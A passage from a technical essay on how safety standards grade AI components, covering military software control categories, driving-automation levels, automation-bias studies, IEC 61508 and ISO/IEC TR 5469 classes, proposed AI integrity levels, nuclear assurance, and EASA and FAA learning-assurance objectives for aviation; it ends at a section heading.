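The US Department of Defense grades authority and harm together in its system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012, amended 2023). For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a mishap with its probability. Software's failure probability is hard to estimate, so for software they combine severity with a *software control category* instead. Hobbs and Li list the five categories, which range from no safety impact up to autonomous control.

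- **Autonomous (1):** the software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can step in to prevent the mishap.
- **Semi-autonomous (2):** the software controls the equipment, but an independent safety mechanism has time to step in. This category also includes a display to which an operator must react at once to prevent a mishap.
- **Redundant fault-tolerant (3):** the software gives commands that something or someone else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, and several independent mechanisms guard against each hazard.
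- **Influential (4):** the software informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- **No safety impact (5):** the software has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety-related information.

Developers look up the category and the severity in a table to find the *software criticality index*, on which 1 is the strictest.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
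|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the *level of rigour*. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis too. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work beyond establishing that the software has no safety impact.

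For example, a $20 million military drone might use a trained model to find the runway and land without a pilot. A separate, conventional monitor compares the drone's height and position with a safe approach path and can abort the landing in time, so the software is semi-autonomous, which is Category 2. A crash would probably destroy the drone, and the standard counts a loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. Category 2 with catastrophic severity gives index 1, so the developers must do the full set of analyses. If they skip any, the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk.

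Removing the monitor would move the drone to category 1, but the index would stay at 1. In this column of the table, a single safety mechanism therefore does not reduce the rigour required. To reach index 2, the designers would have to put the software in category 3, for instance by having a remote operator complete each landing command and adding several independent checks on the runway position. They would then not have to analyse the code, but this saves little work for a neural network, because a reviewer learns little from reading millions of numbers.

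The military scheme also treats displays differently from EASA's. For example, a model might highlight power lines on the display of a helicopter pilot who is flying low in poor light and must turn as soon as one appears. This is Level 1A on EASA's scale, because the model provides information and the pilot has full authority. The military standard classes the model as semi-autonomous, because missing a power line would lead directly to a mishap, and gives it an index of 1 because lives are at stake. The military category takes into account how much time and how many other defences remain if the software is wrong, whereas a developer using EASA's scale would consider those in the safety assessment.

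### Driving-automation levels are not safety grades

The best-known authority scale is SAE International's J3016, which has six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under stated conditions, called its operational design domain, and a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 car also drives itself only under stated conditions, but it can bring itself to a safe stop without help if something goes wrong. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a human driver could.

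SAE intended these numbers to describe who does what, but people often read them as marks for quality or safety and assume that a Level 4 car must be safer than a Level 2 car. A car maker doesn't have to pass a test of competence to describe a feature as Level 4. Even a badly designed car is Level 4 if its maker designed it to work without a driver.

The automatic emergency brake from the worked ASIL example illustrates the same point at the other end of the scale. J3016 puts emergency braking at Level 0 because it acts only briefly and does not take over any sustained part of the driving. Yet braking hard for the shadow of a bridge called for ASIL C. A Level 4 shuttle that carries parcels around a fenced yard at walking pace could need a lower ASIL.

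J3016 also differs from EASA's scale because its level depends on which feature the driver has switched on, while EASA's level stays fixed for the life of the design. Under J3016, the same car may be at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later, when the driver has to watch the road again.

### Whether people catch the errors

The lower levels of all these scales depend on a person noticing when the AI is wrong. But people tend to accept what an automated system suggests and overlook what it fails to flag. Psychologists call this *automation bias* and have measured it in several professions.

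Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. Each image appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 AI ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
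|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong. Every image came with a suggestion, so the results do not show how well the same readers would have done without one. The readers also knew they were in an experiment, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, a much higher error rate than any hospital would accept. People would have less reason to stay alert with a more reliable system.

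In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, half of them with a computer that pointed out events needing a response. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the same events among students without it. The gauges showed both groups everything they needed. The students were not airline pilots, but inexperience cannot easily explain the size of the gap, because both groups had the same training.

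These results suggest that a safety case can overestimate how much a human check reduces risk. Suppose a model is wrong once in 1,000 uses, and the analysts assume that its user catches nine errors out of ten. They would expect one uncaught error in 10,000 uses. If the user instead catches errors only as often as the very experienced radiologists rated the misleading cases correctly, the figure is about one in 1,800. For the inexperienced group, it is about one in 1,250. In both cases, the check prevents less than half of the errors, instead of the assumed 90%. Reading mammograms is a different task from watching a runway display, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold in a cockpit.

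### What can make oversight work

Training is the usual remedy for over-reliance on AI, but on its own it seems to be only a partial one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received sound advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the others 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because every doctor had the training, the trial doesn't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

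Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested training more directly in *Automation Bias and Errors*. In their simulated flight task, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but no better at noticing events the computer had missed. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a second person who watches the same display and hears the same prompt isn't an independent check.

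Another remedy is to show how uncertain the AI's answer is, so that people know when to look more closely. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that a confidence score helped people trust a model more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not. Their final decisions were no more accurate, perhaps because they knew little that the model did not. A pilot who can look out of the window has more information to check the model against. But the display is only useful if the stated confidence is accurate, and a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer when it meets conditions that were missing from its training data.

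Having people reach their own view first is more promising. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations of an AI's suggestions with designs that forced people to think, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than the explanations did, but people liked them least, and a busy inspector may look for ways around them. When people have only seconds to react, they have no time for a separate judgement. Hobbs and Li distinguish a person *in the loop*, who approves each action, from a person *on the loop*, who supervises while the system acts. They consider approval more suitable for tasks such as planning a route, where long periods pass between decisions.

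EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It expects the human to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes air traffic controllers who are highly trained in their core task, have learned the AI system's known limitations, and have the authority to change a flight's path and instruct its pilot accordingly. A controller without that authority could spot an error and still be unable to prevent the harm.

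EASA also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. Boeing's simulator tests for MCAS left out the warnings that would accompany a real sensor fault, so they could not show whether pilots could do what was expected of them in that situation. For a runway display, a fairer test would put ordinary crews in a simulator at the end of a long flight, in fog, and show them a wrong outline without telling them to expect one.

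## Grading the AI technology itself

The evidence an assessor can gather about a component depends on how it works inside, although its required level and authority level do not. Standards committees and researchers have therefore begun to grade the technology as well, mostly according to how far existing safety methods work on it.

### What IEC 61508 advises against

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives its advice on AI in one row of a table. The table, in the part of the standard on software, rates techniques for designing software architecture at each SIL. Row 5, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is rated neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

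*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) quotes the clause that explains this row. The clause describes AI that forecasts faults from trends, corrects them, and supports maintenance and supervision. For example, a program might detect that a pressure sensor is drifting and adjust its readings. The next row gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, read the two rows together as advice against control systems that respond unpredictably to their own faults. A network that finds people in camera images does not correct faults, so on this reading the AI row does not cover it.

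Many engineers have read the row as a general ban. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the standard advises against any use of AI at SIL 2 and above, and *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives the same account. The car standard, ISO 26262, does not mention AI. The 2022 paper concludes from this that car makers may use AI, while the blog post concludes that in theory the IEC advice applies to them too.

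Even on the broad reading, a developer may use a technique that is "not recommended", but has to explain the choice during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. The narrow reading does not by itself permit deep networks, because IEC 61508 also requires software to be correct against its specification, understandable, predictable and testable. Most of these are hard to achieve with a deep network, whichever row applies. The committee is reviewing the row for the next edition.

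The European railway software standard, EN 50716, has its own table row on AI and machine learning. In April 2026, the standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to clear up misunderstandings about that row. The draft, part of which appears in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, limits the row to software that runs in the railway system and states that it does not directly apply to support tools or the writing of source code. It adds guidance but no new requirements. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), railways do not currently use AI for functions that need a high SIL, such as detecting obstacles on the track.

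### Three classes and six usage levels

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a fuller scheme in January 2024 as a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. India adopted the identical text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under this scheme, AI technology is Class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. It is Class II if those standards are not enough by themselves but developers can identify extra methods to make up the difference. It is Class III if existing standards do not cover it and no adequate extra methods are known.

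A separate scale grades what the AI is for.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in a safety-related system that can act on its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Runs in a safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety-related function that can decide automatically |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop a function that cannot decide automatically |
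| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have isolated it |

At levels A1 to C, developers of a Class I component can apply the existing standards. For Class II, they need an "appropriate set of requirements", which combines the ideas of those standards with additional methods. For Class III, TR 5469 gives no way to proceed at any of these levels, because no methods known when it was published would reduce the risk enough. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning in service.

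All the Class II entries from A1 to C use the same phrase, so a developer cannot tell from the table how much more evidence A1 needs than C. Developers have to work out the requirements themselves for three stages: collecting the data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, they choose the properties they want, find methods of achieving them, and set criteria for accepting the result. For a person detector, one desired property might be that the data includes people who are crouching or using wheelchairs. The method could be an audit of the images, and the criterion could be a minimum number of images of each kind.

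The boundary between Class II and Class III depends on the methods available, so a better verification technique could move a component from Class III to Class II without any change to the component. A component's class is therefore meaningful only alongside the date it was assigned and the methods it was based on.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that TR 5469 treats AI as an oracle, a store of knowledge that other software queries for a prediction. His counter-examples include a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s, with neural networks that helped the pilot keep control after the loss of some control surfaces. Such a controller sends commands to the aircraft, and nothing queries it. The wording Ladkin quotes pairs an algorithm with a model, whereas the text adopted in India pairs a model with its parameters, which suits a flight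 controller better. His objection also matters less for the classes themselves, since a developer can apply them without thinking of AI as an oracle.

### Classifying three components

Suppose an algorithm learns from plant records when to trip a reactor and produces a small decision tree of six yes-or-no tests on pressure, temperature and flow. The tree can shut off the feed by itself, so its usage level is A1. Engineers can read all six tests, compare them with what they know of the chemistry, and try inputs on either side of each limit. TR 5469 allows developers to treat learned parameters as Class I if they can analyse and verify them in this way. The existing standards therefore apply, at whatever SIL the hazard requires. If the designers replaced the tree with a vote among five hundred larger ones, reviewers might no longer be able to follow the logic, and the component could lose its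 Class I status.

A camera watches the area around an industrial robot, and a deep vision network stops the robot when a person comes too close. This use is also A1. Reviewers can check the software libraries that run the network with existing methods, so those are Class I, but the deep model itself is expected to be Class II or III under TR 5469. Its class depends largely on whether engineers can specify the task. They cannot fully specify pedestrian detection on a public road, but existing machinery standards define person detection in measurable terms, such as a number of pixels that must return a value within a stated tolerance. With a fixed camera, steady lighting and a definition of this kind, the developers might find enough extra methods for Class II, while the same network on a road could be Class III.

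The engineers could also give the network a different job. If a conventional light curtain stops the robot and the network only slows it when someone approaches, the usage level is C, because the network affects how often the light curtain has to act. If the network just counts visitors, on a computer with no connection to the robot, the level is D. TR 5469 provides a route for using a Class III network only in the last of these three jobs.

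*A language model as a design tool.* An engineer asks a language model to write the code for the reactor trip. The finished trip will act automatically, so the usage level is B1. The language model is hard to place above Class III, and the table has no route for Class III at B1. But its output is ordinary code, so reviewers can check it against the requirements and test every branch. The safety argument can then rest on their checks instead of on the language model.

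Those checks need to be independent. If the same language model also writes the tests, it may repeat a misunderstanding of the requirements that is already in the code, and the tests will pass. The railway draft amendment also warns that the models behind cloud-based tools may change between uses. It advises developers to record the versions they used and consider keeping local copies, so that they can reproduce the result years later.

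### From a report to requirements

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, in a working group of AI and functional safety experts. The original proposal, in BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, argues that gaps in the general safety standards make it hard for industries to adopt AI.

The specification has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 on its project page *Artificial intelligence* as a document for use with existing functional safety standards, so developers would still take their SIL from IEC 61508 or their industry's equivalent. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It also covers tools that verify safety functions, which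 the scope of TR 5469 did not mention.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project record shows that Part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 3, which contains the examples, had reached the committee draft stage by spring 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April. National standards bodies comment on a committee draft before the text is settled, so the examples could still change.

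### Whether AI needs its own integrity level

A classification like this does not assign an integrity level, and researchers disagree about whether AI should have a special one. Braband and Schäbe argue that it can use the ordinary SIL. A hazard analyst treats any control system as a black box and considers what happens if its output is wrong, so an AI system gets a SIL by the same method as any other. TR 5469 likewise holds that a system's required level does not depend on whether it contains AI.

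Braband and Schäbe think AI needs a different kind of assessment because careful development cannot remove all errors from a trained model. They propose counting those errors as random failures and giving them a share of the failure probability that the safety integrity level (SIL) allows.

They illustrate this with a system that measures one number for each object and labels the object "right" if the number is above a threshold and "left" if it is not. Suppose that labelling a left object "right" is dangerous. At SIL 1, the system may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and then divide the algorithm's share:

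0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Here α is the probability that a left object's measurement is above the threshold. The developers have to estimate the average and spread of left objects' measurements from a sample. γ is the probability that a cautious limit on one of these estimates is still too optimistic, and it counts twice because there are two estimates.

If the measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the developers know it exactly, they can put the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the average. If they have only 100 sample objects, they must allow for the true average and spread being larger than the sample's, which moves the threshold to about 2.6 sample standard deviations above the sample average. Dividing the SIL 4 limit of 0.0001 in the same proportions moves it to about 6.1. The system will then label more right objects "left", which may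 be harmless but makes it less useful. The calculation also assumes that the distribution stays normal far outside the sample's range, and 100 objects are too few to check this. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because they assumed that they knew the true distribution.

Their proposal counts the model's errors in the same calculation as hardware failures, so nobody can leave them out. However, a model's errors cluster in particular conditions. A person detector's average error rate over a year could meet the SIL even if the robot were dangerous every clear January morning, when low sun shines into the camera. This matters most at SIL 3 and 4, where a few unusual conditions can account for all the failures the level allows.

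Braband and Schäbe also suggest that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. But the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions could have overridden every one, so the ability to override is a weak reason to omit the SIL.

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) proposes an additional level, the AI-SIL. Developers would first set the SIL from the hazard as usual. They would then grade the complexity of the AI's task by its input entropy (roughly, how varied and unpredictable the inputs are) and its output non-determinism (roughly, how far the task leaves the right output open). Combining that grade with the SIL would give the AI-SIL, which developers would use to choose development and verification methods.

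The reactor tree's three sensors, with 1,000 possible readings each, have at most about 30 bits of input entropy. The person detector's grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has at most 80,000 bits, although the real figure is much lower because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If both components had to meet SIL 2, the detector's AI-SIL would require more demanding work than the tree's. An ordinary SIL does not record this difference, even though it affects the evidence an assessor will need.

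Entropy is an imperfect guide to difficulty, however. A network that only has to tell whether the lights are on may receive the same images as the person detector, yet its task is far easier. The larger problem is deciding what a high AI-SIL should require. Higher levels work for conventional software because engineers have stricter methods to apply and a long record of their results. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, points out that the methods used to build AI are very different from those that safety standards recommend, so developers need alternative safety arguments. Until methods for trained models have a comparable record, a higher AI-SIL can require more work without anyone knowing how much it improves safety.

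Braband and Schäbe are therefore right to keep the required level independent of the technology. Diemert and colleagues make a good case for also recording the task's complexity, but a separate grade would do this without adding a second number that people could mistake for a SIL.

### How feasible it is to justify AI on a nuclear site

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to examine how nuclear sites might use AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) distinguishes symbolic AI, whose rules people write, from non-symbolic AI, which usually learns from data. Ladkin makes a similar distinction and considers most symbolic AI suitable for standard verification methods. The reactor tree doesn't fit this division, because an algorithm learned it but engineers can still read it.

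Adelard expects most AI on nuclear sites in the near future to use machine learning. It distinguishes models that finish training before use from models that keep learning in operation. For models that keep learning, developers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

A safety case for computer-based systems on a UK nuclear site has two "legs": a demonstration of excellent development and an independent assessment of the finished system. Machine learning weakens both. Good practice in AI development is still unsettled, and even a developer who follows it cannot trace the intended behaviour into the trained model. Independent assessors can use static analysis to prove that the code running the model will not crash, but they often have only black-box tests for the model itself.

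Like Braband and Schäbe, Adelard finds it more practical to treat an AI component's errors as random, although in principle they are systematic. It adds that many established techniques for analysing random failures trace a system's failure back to a part, which engineers cannot do inside a complex model. Some tasks also lack a clear definition of failure. For example, if a planning system takes an unusual first step towards a good result, its supervisor may not be able to tell whether the system has failed.

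Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, and that the obstacles are "effectively insurmountable" for all but the simplest applications. This is more pessimistic about trained models than Class II suggests. The two views are compatible if the extra methods for Class II include safeguards outside the model, as they do in TR 5469. Adelard likewise expects any justification to rest mainly on the wider system, including the people who use it.

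AI may still have a place on a nuclear site, because UK law requires operators to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, and AI can remove some risks as well as add them. For example, a robot might inspect a highly radioactive room so that no worker has to enter it. Its vision model could be far too unreliable for a reactor shutdown system but still acceptable here, if it made the inspection safer overall and the remaining risk was tolerable. Adelard recommends that researchers test assurance methods on AI that informs, advises or has limited control, such as changing one setting within a fixed range, before they attempt full autonomy.

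## Aviation: what each level demands of a trained model

An aircraft developer uses a DAL's letter mainly to look up which tasks it must complete and which of them a second person must check. Aviation has had a list of these tasks for conventional software for decades, and EASA and the standards committees are now writing one for trained models.

### The list for conventional software

The software list is in DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. It consists of *objectives*, which are things the developer has to show, such as that the code complies with the design. Some objectives require *independence*, which means somebody other than the author must do the check.

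| DAL | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

The requirements increase most between level D and level C. At D, the developer tests the software against its high-level requirements, but nobody has to examine the detailed design or the code. At C, the developer must check both and show that the tests have run every statement. At B, the tests must also take every decision in the code both ways. Level A adds only two objectives to B: tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself, and the developer must verify any machine instructions that have no counterpart in the source code.

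Levels A and B differ more in who does the checking. At C and D, only quality assurance objectives require independence, and quality assurance staff check that the team followed its own plans. A programmer may therefore review their own code at C but not at B.

DO-178C still applies to the code that runs a trained model. A reviewer can check the routine that multiplies a network's weights as thoroughly as any other routine. But the routine treats the weights as data, so a developer could meet all 62 DAL C objectives without learning whether a model built to find runways can find them. Learning assurance is meant to fill this gap.

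### The W-shaped process

Developers assure a unit called the *machine-learning constituent*, which SAE International and EUROCAE define as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. In a runway detector, it might comprise the program that crops the camera image, the network, and the program that converts the network's output into corner positions. Developers have to assure all three together because a cropping mistake can make the output as wrong as poor training can.

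Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and tests up the other. Learning assurance has two Vs in a row, which make a W. In the first, developers train a model and verify it on their own computers. In the second, they put the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. The steps below use EASA's example of a visual landing system, but the figures are invented.

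The engineers responsible for the whole landing system first set the constituent's requirements. For example, it might have to place all four runway corners within three pixels of their true positions in 99.9% of images, and report when conditions are outside its limits. EASA also expects requirements for information security and for the data the aircraft records.

The developers then define the operational design domain with measurable parameters, such as distance from the runway, lateral offset, sun height, visibility, runway surface and surrounding terrain. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that EASA treats this domain as a substitute for traceability. Developers cannot link a model's output to a written rule, but they can show that it was produced in conditions they had declared. If they divide each of the six parameters into four ranges, there are 4^6, or 4,096,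 combinations. A collection of 50,000 images would average about 12 per combination, and many combinations would have none because few aircraft land in the worst weather.

The developers next set requirements for the quality of images and labels, then divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model, the validation set to compare versions during training, and the test set for the final check. This division is easy to get wrong with video because neighbouring frames are almost identical. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 1,800 images during a one-minute approach. If the developers shuffled the frames before dividing them, the test set would contain near-copies of the training images and the model's score would be too high. They need to keep all the images from each flight in the same set, and preferably all the images from each airport.

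During training, the developers record the model's design, learning algorithm and settings so that they can repeat the process. They also check that the model is neither too simple to capture what runways look like nor so flexible that it fits accidental details of the training images. They must formally qualify the training software if they want to rely on it as evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred approach is to rely on this software as little as possible and concentrate the checks on the fixed model that training produces.

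At the end of the first V, the developers test the trained model against its requirements. They then prepare it for the aircraft's computer, which usually has less memory and processing power than the machines they trained it on. They often store each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves only 256 possible values. Each rounding error is tiny, but millions of them together can shift the model's estimate of where a runway corner is.

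The developers therefore repeat the main tests on the converted model. Suppose the original met the three-pixel limit in 99.93% of test images and the converted version meets it in 99.88%. The constituent now fails its requirement, even if its code complies with DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can verify this kind of fidelity only after putting the individual pieces of software and hardware together.

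### How the tables select objectives

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, turns these steps into numbered objectives, including sixteen on training and checking the model and twelve on implementing it. Tables in chapter D show whether each objective is mandatory with independence, mandatory without independence, or optional at each assurance level. They also show the lowest AI level, from 1A to 2B, at which each objective applies.

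A detector that only outlines the runway for the pilot, at DAL C and AI Level 1A, must meet the objectives marked for DAL C, except those that apply only from Level 1B up. If the same detector later steered the aircraft under the pilot's direction, its AI level would rise to 2A and it would have to meet more objectives, even if its DAL stayed the same.

| Objective | What the developer must do | For the runway detector |
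|---|---|---|
| DM-06 | Divide the data into separate training, validation and test sets | Keep some airports for testing only |
| LM-04 | Give numerical limits on how much performance may drop on new inputs | Predict the error rate at airports missing from the training images |
| LM-13 | Verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Add glare, raindrops and camera faults to the test images |
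| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion has not harmed the model's properties | Compare the 32-bit and 8-bit versions |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate its confidence in each output | Mark an uncertain outline on the display |
| EXP-05 | Have the system monitor whether its inputs are within the limits for which its performance is guaranteed | Warn the crew when fog is thicker than the model can handle |

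All six apply at DAL C. At DAL D, the developer must still separate the data and test for robustness, but the other four and about half of the sixteen training objectives appear to be optional. Much of the extra work therefore comes from moving from DAL D to DAL C, as in DO-178C.

#### Generalisation bounds

LM-04 is the most mathematical of the six. A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training data. In classical learning theory, leaving out constants and smaller terms, the bound has this form:

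gap ≈ √(d / n)

n is the number of independent training examples, and d measures how many different patterns the model can fit. For a simple model with d = 10 and 50,000 images, the gap is about 0.014, which is small enough to be useful. The error rate on new images should be at most about 1.4 percentage points higher than on the training images.

For a large network, d is typically at least as large as the number of adjustable numbers. With a million adjustable numbers and the same images, the formula gives a gap of about 4.5, or 450 percentage points. This bound is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Real networks usually have a far smaller gap, and researchers have derived tighter bounds for some of them, but these are seldom tight enough to show that a network meets a requirement like 99.9%.

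Objective LM-14 also requires the developer to verify the predicted bounds on the test set, but a bound of 450 percentage points would pass any test. In practice, the persuasive evidence for a large network is its measured error on new images. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe compliance with LM-04 as a mixture of extensive testing and theory.

#### Robustness and input monitoring

For LM-13, the developers might add simulated raindrops to the test images and check that the corners stay within three pixels. They have to decide which adverse conditions to include. The model can pass every robustness test and still fail in a condition they didn't think of, such as insects on the camera housing.

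For EXP-05, EASA expects the system to check both the range of its inputs and their distribution. Suppose the declared domain includes wet runways and a sun only five degrees above the horizon, but every low-sun image in the training set shows a dry runway. A wet runway under a low sun passes each range check, although no training image shows the glare they produce together. Checking the distribution could reveal the unusual combination, but it is harder to do because the monitor needs a measure of what counts as unusual, and that measure can be wrong.

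### Objectives that nobody can fully verify

Developers cannot fully verify some of EASA's objectives with the available tests. Under LM-12, for example, they must verify that the trained model is stable across its entire operational design domain, meaning that a slight change in the image does not cause a large change in the output. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove this for every small change to one image, but developers cannot repeat the proof for every image a camera might take, so they have to test a sample.

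Under ET-02, an ethics objective that is stricter still, developers should ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". They could measure over-reliance with pilots in a simulator and redesign the display to reduce it, but no experiment could show that the risk is zero. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions show roughly how large the risk can be.

Developers also lack complete instructions for meeting the objectives. Issue 02 describes anticipated means of compliance only where EASA found this practicable, and EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Where the paper does not specify a method, two developers could use quite different ones and both believe they had complied.

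EASA acknowledges that means of compliance are unavailable for some of the challenging objectives at the highest levels, and gives this as a reason for limiting where developers may use trained models at first. It expects certification projects, industry standards and research to supply more methods. Its MLEAP research project, for example, has studied generalisation, data completeness and robustness. If developers can only partly meet the learning assurance or explainability objectives, EASA allows them to add safeguards around the model to deal with the remaining risk.

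This is a reasonable answer for stability and generalisation at the lower levels, where a safeguard can limit the harm from a gap in the evidence. It does not work for over-reliance, because ET-02 is an ethics objective and EASA states that these safeguards cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, security or ethics objectives. Requiring developers to reduce over-reliance to an acceptable level would give them something they could demonstrate.

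### Limits on the assurance level

Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept no machine-learning constituent that contains items at DAL A or B. This limit allows Daedalean's planned assistant, at level C, but excludes its planned system for direct control, at level B. Developers also may not assign an item a lower level just because it is inside a machine-learning constituent.

The limit is stricter for air traffic systems on the ground. Their software has its own scales, AL and SWAL, where 1 is the strictest level. EASA excludes AL 1 to 3 and SWAL 1 and 2, although its tables put AL 3 and SWAL 2 in the same column as DAL C. A model at an equivalent level could therefore be acceptable in a cockpit but not in a control tower.

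ARP6983 / ED-324, the industry standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are writing, has slightly different limits. The August 2025 draft allows models up to DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2, which is one step further than EASA for ground systems. If the hazard assessment produces a higher level, developers cannot use the standard. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Issue 02 has some provisions for learning from unlabelled data, but Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's initial approvals as limited to offline supervised learning.

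The committee has not yet published the standard. A first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) are due in mid-2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried mainly that the standard might come too late to support the new European rules.

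### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA started with individual products instead of a general list. One of the first was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude, using a small neural network in place of a slow calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the function is at DAL D.

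Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations and recorded this in an *issue paper*, the FAA's usual document for settling a new question in a particular project. The FAA made no concessions for the network being only one part of a larger piece of software.

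This case is also easier than a runway detector because the network replaces a calculation. Engineers can run the original calculation for any weight, wind and temperature, so they can produce as many correct test answers as they like. No program can supply the true runway corners for any photograph, so people have to label the images or measure the aircraft's position by other means. EASA has separate objectives for models that imitate a calculation, which require developers to establish how accurate the original is. The Collins agreement is good evidence that a small network can go through the existing process, but it provides little evidence about networks that interpret images.

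The FAA also has reservations about ARP6983 / ED-324, which it thinks concentrates too much on how people develop a model and too little on the model they deploy. It has described six characteristics for which developers should set requirements and supply evidence:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
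- how large an error to expect when it is in use
- how much statistical confidence its outputs deserve
- how much an output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data covers all valid inputs.

The FAA's argument is strong because a team can follow every step of the W and still produce a detector that misses one runway in a thousand, and that figure matters more to a passenger than the quality of the team's records. But to trust a measured error rate, the FAA would need to know how the team chose the test flights and kept them apart from the training flights, and these are questions about the process. EASA already requires performance measurements, so the two lists of evidence would probably overlap a great deal, although preparing a separate version for each regulator would still cost a developer extra.

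### Turning the guidance into rules

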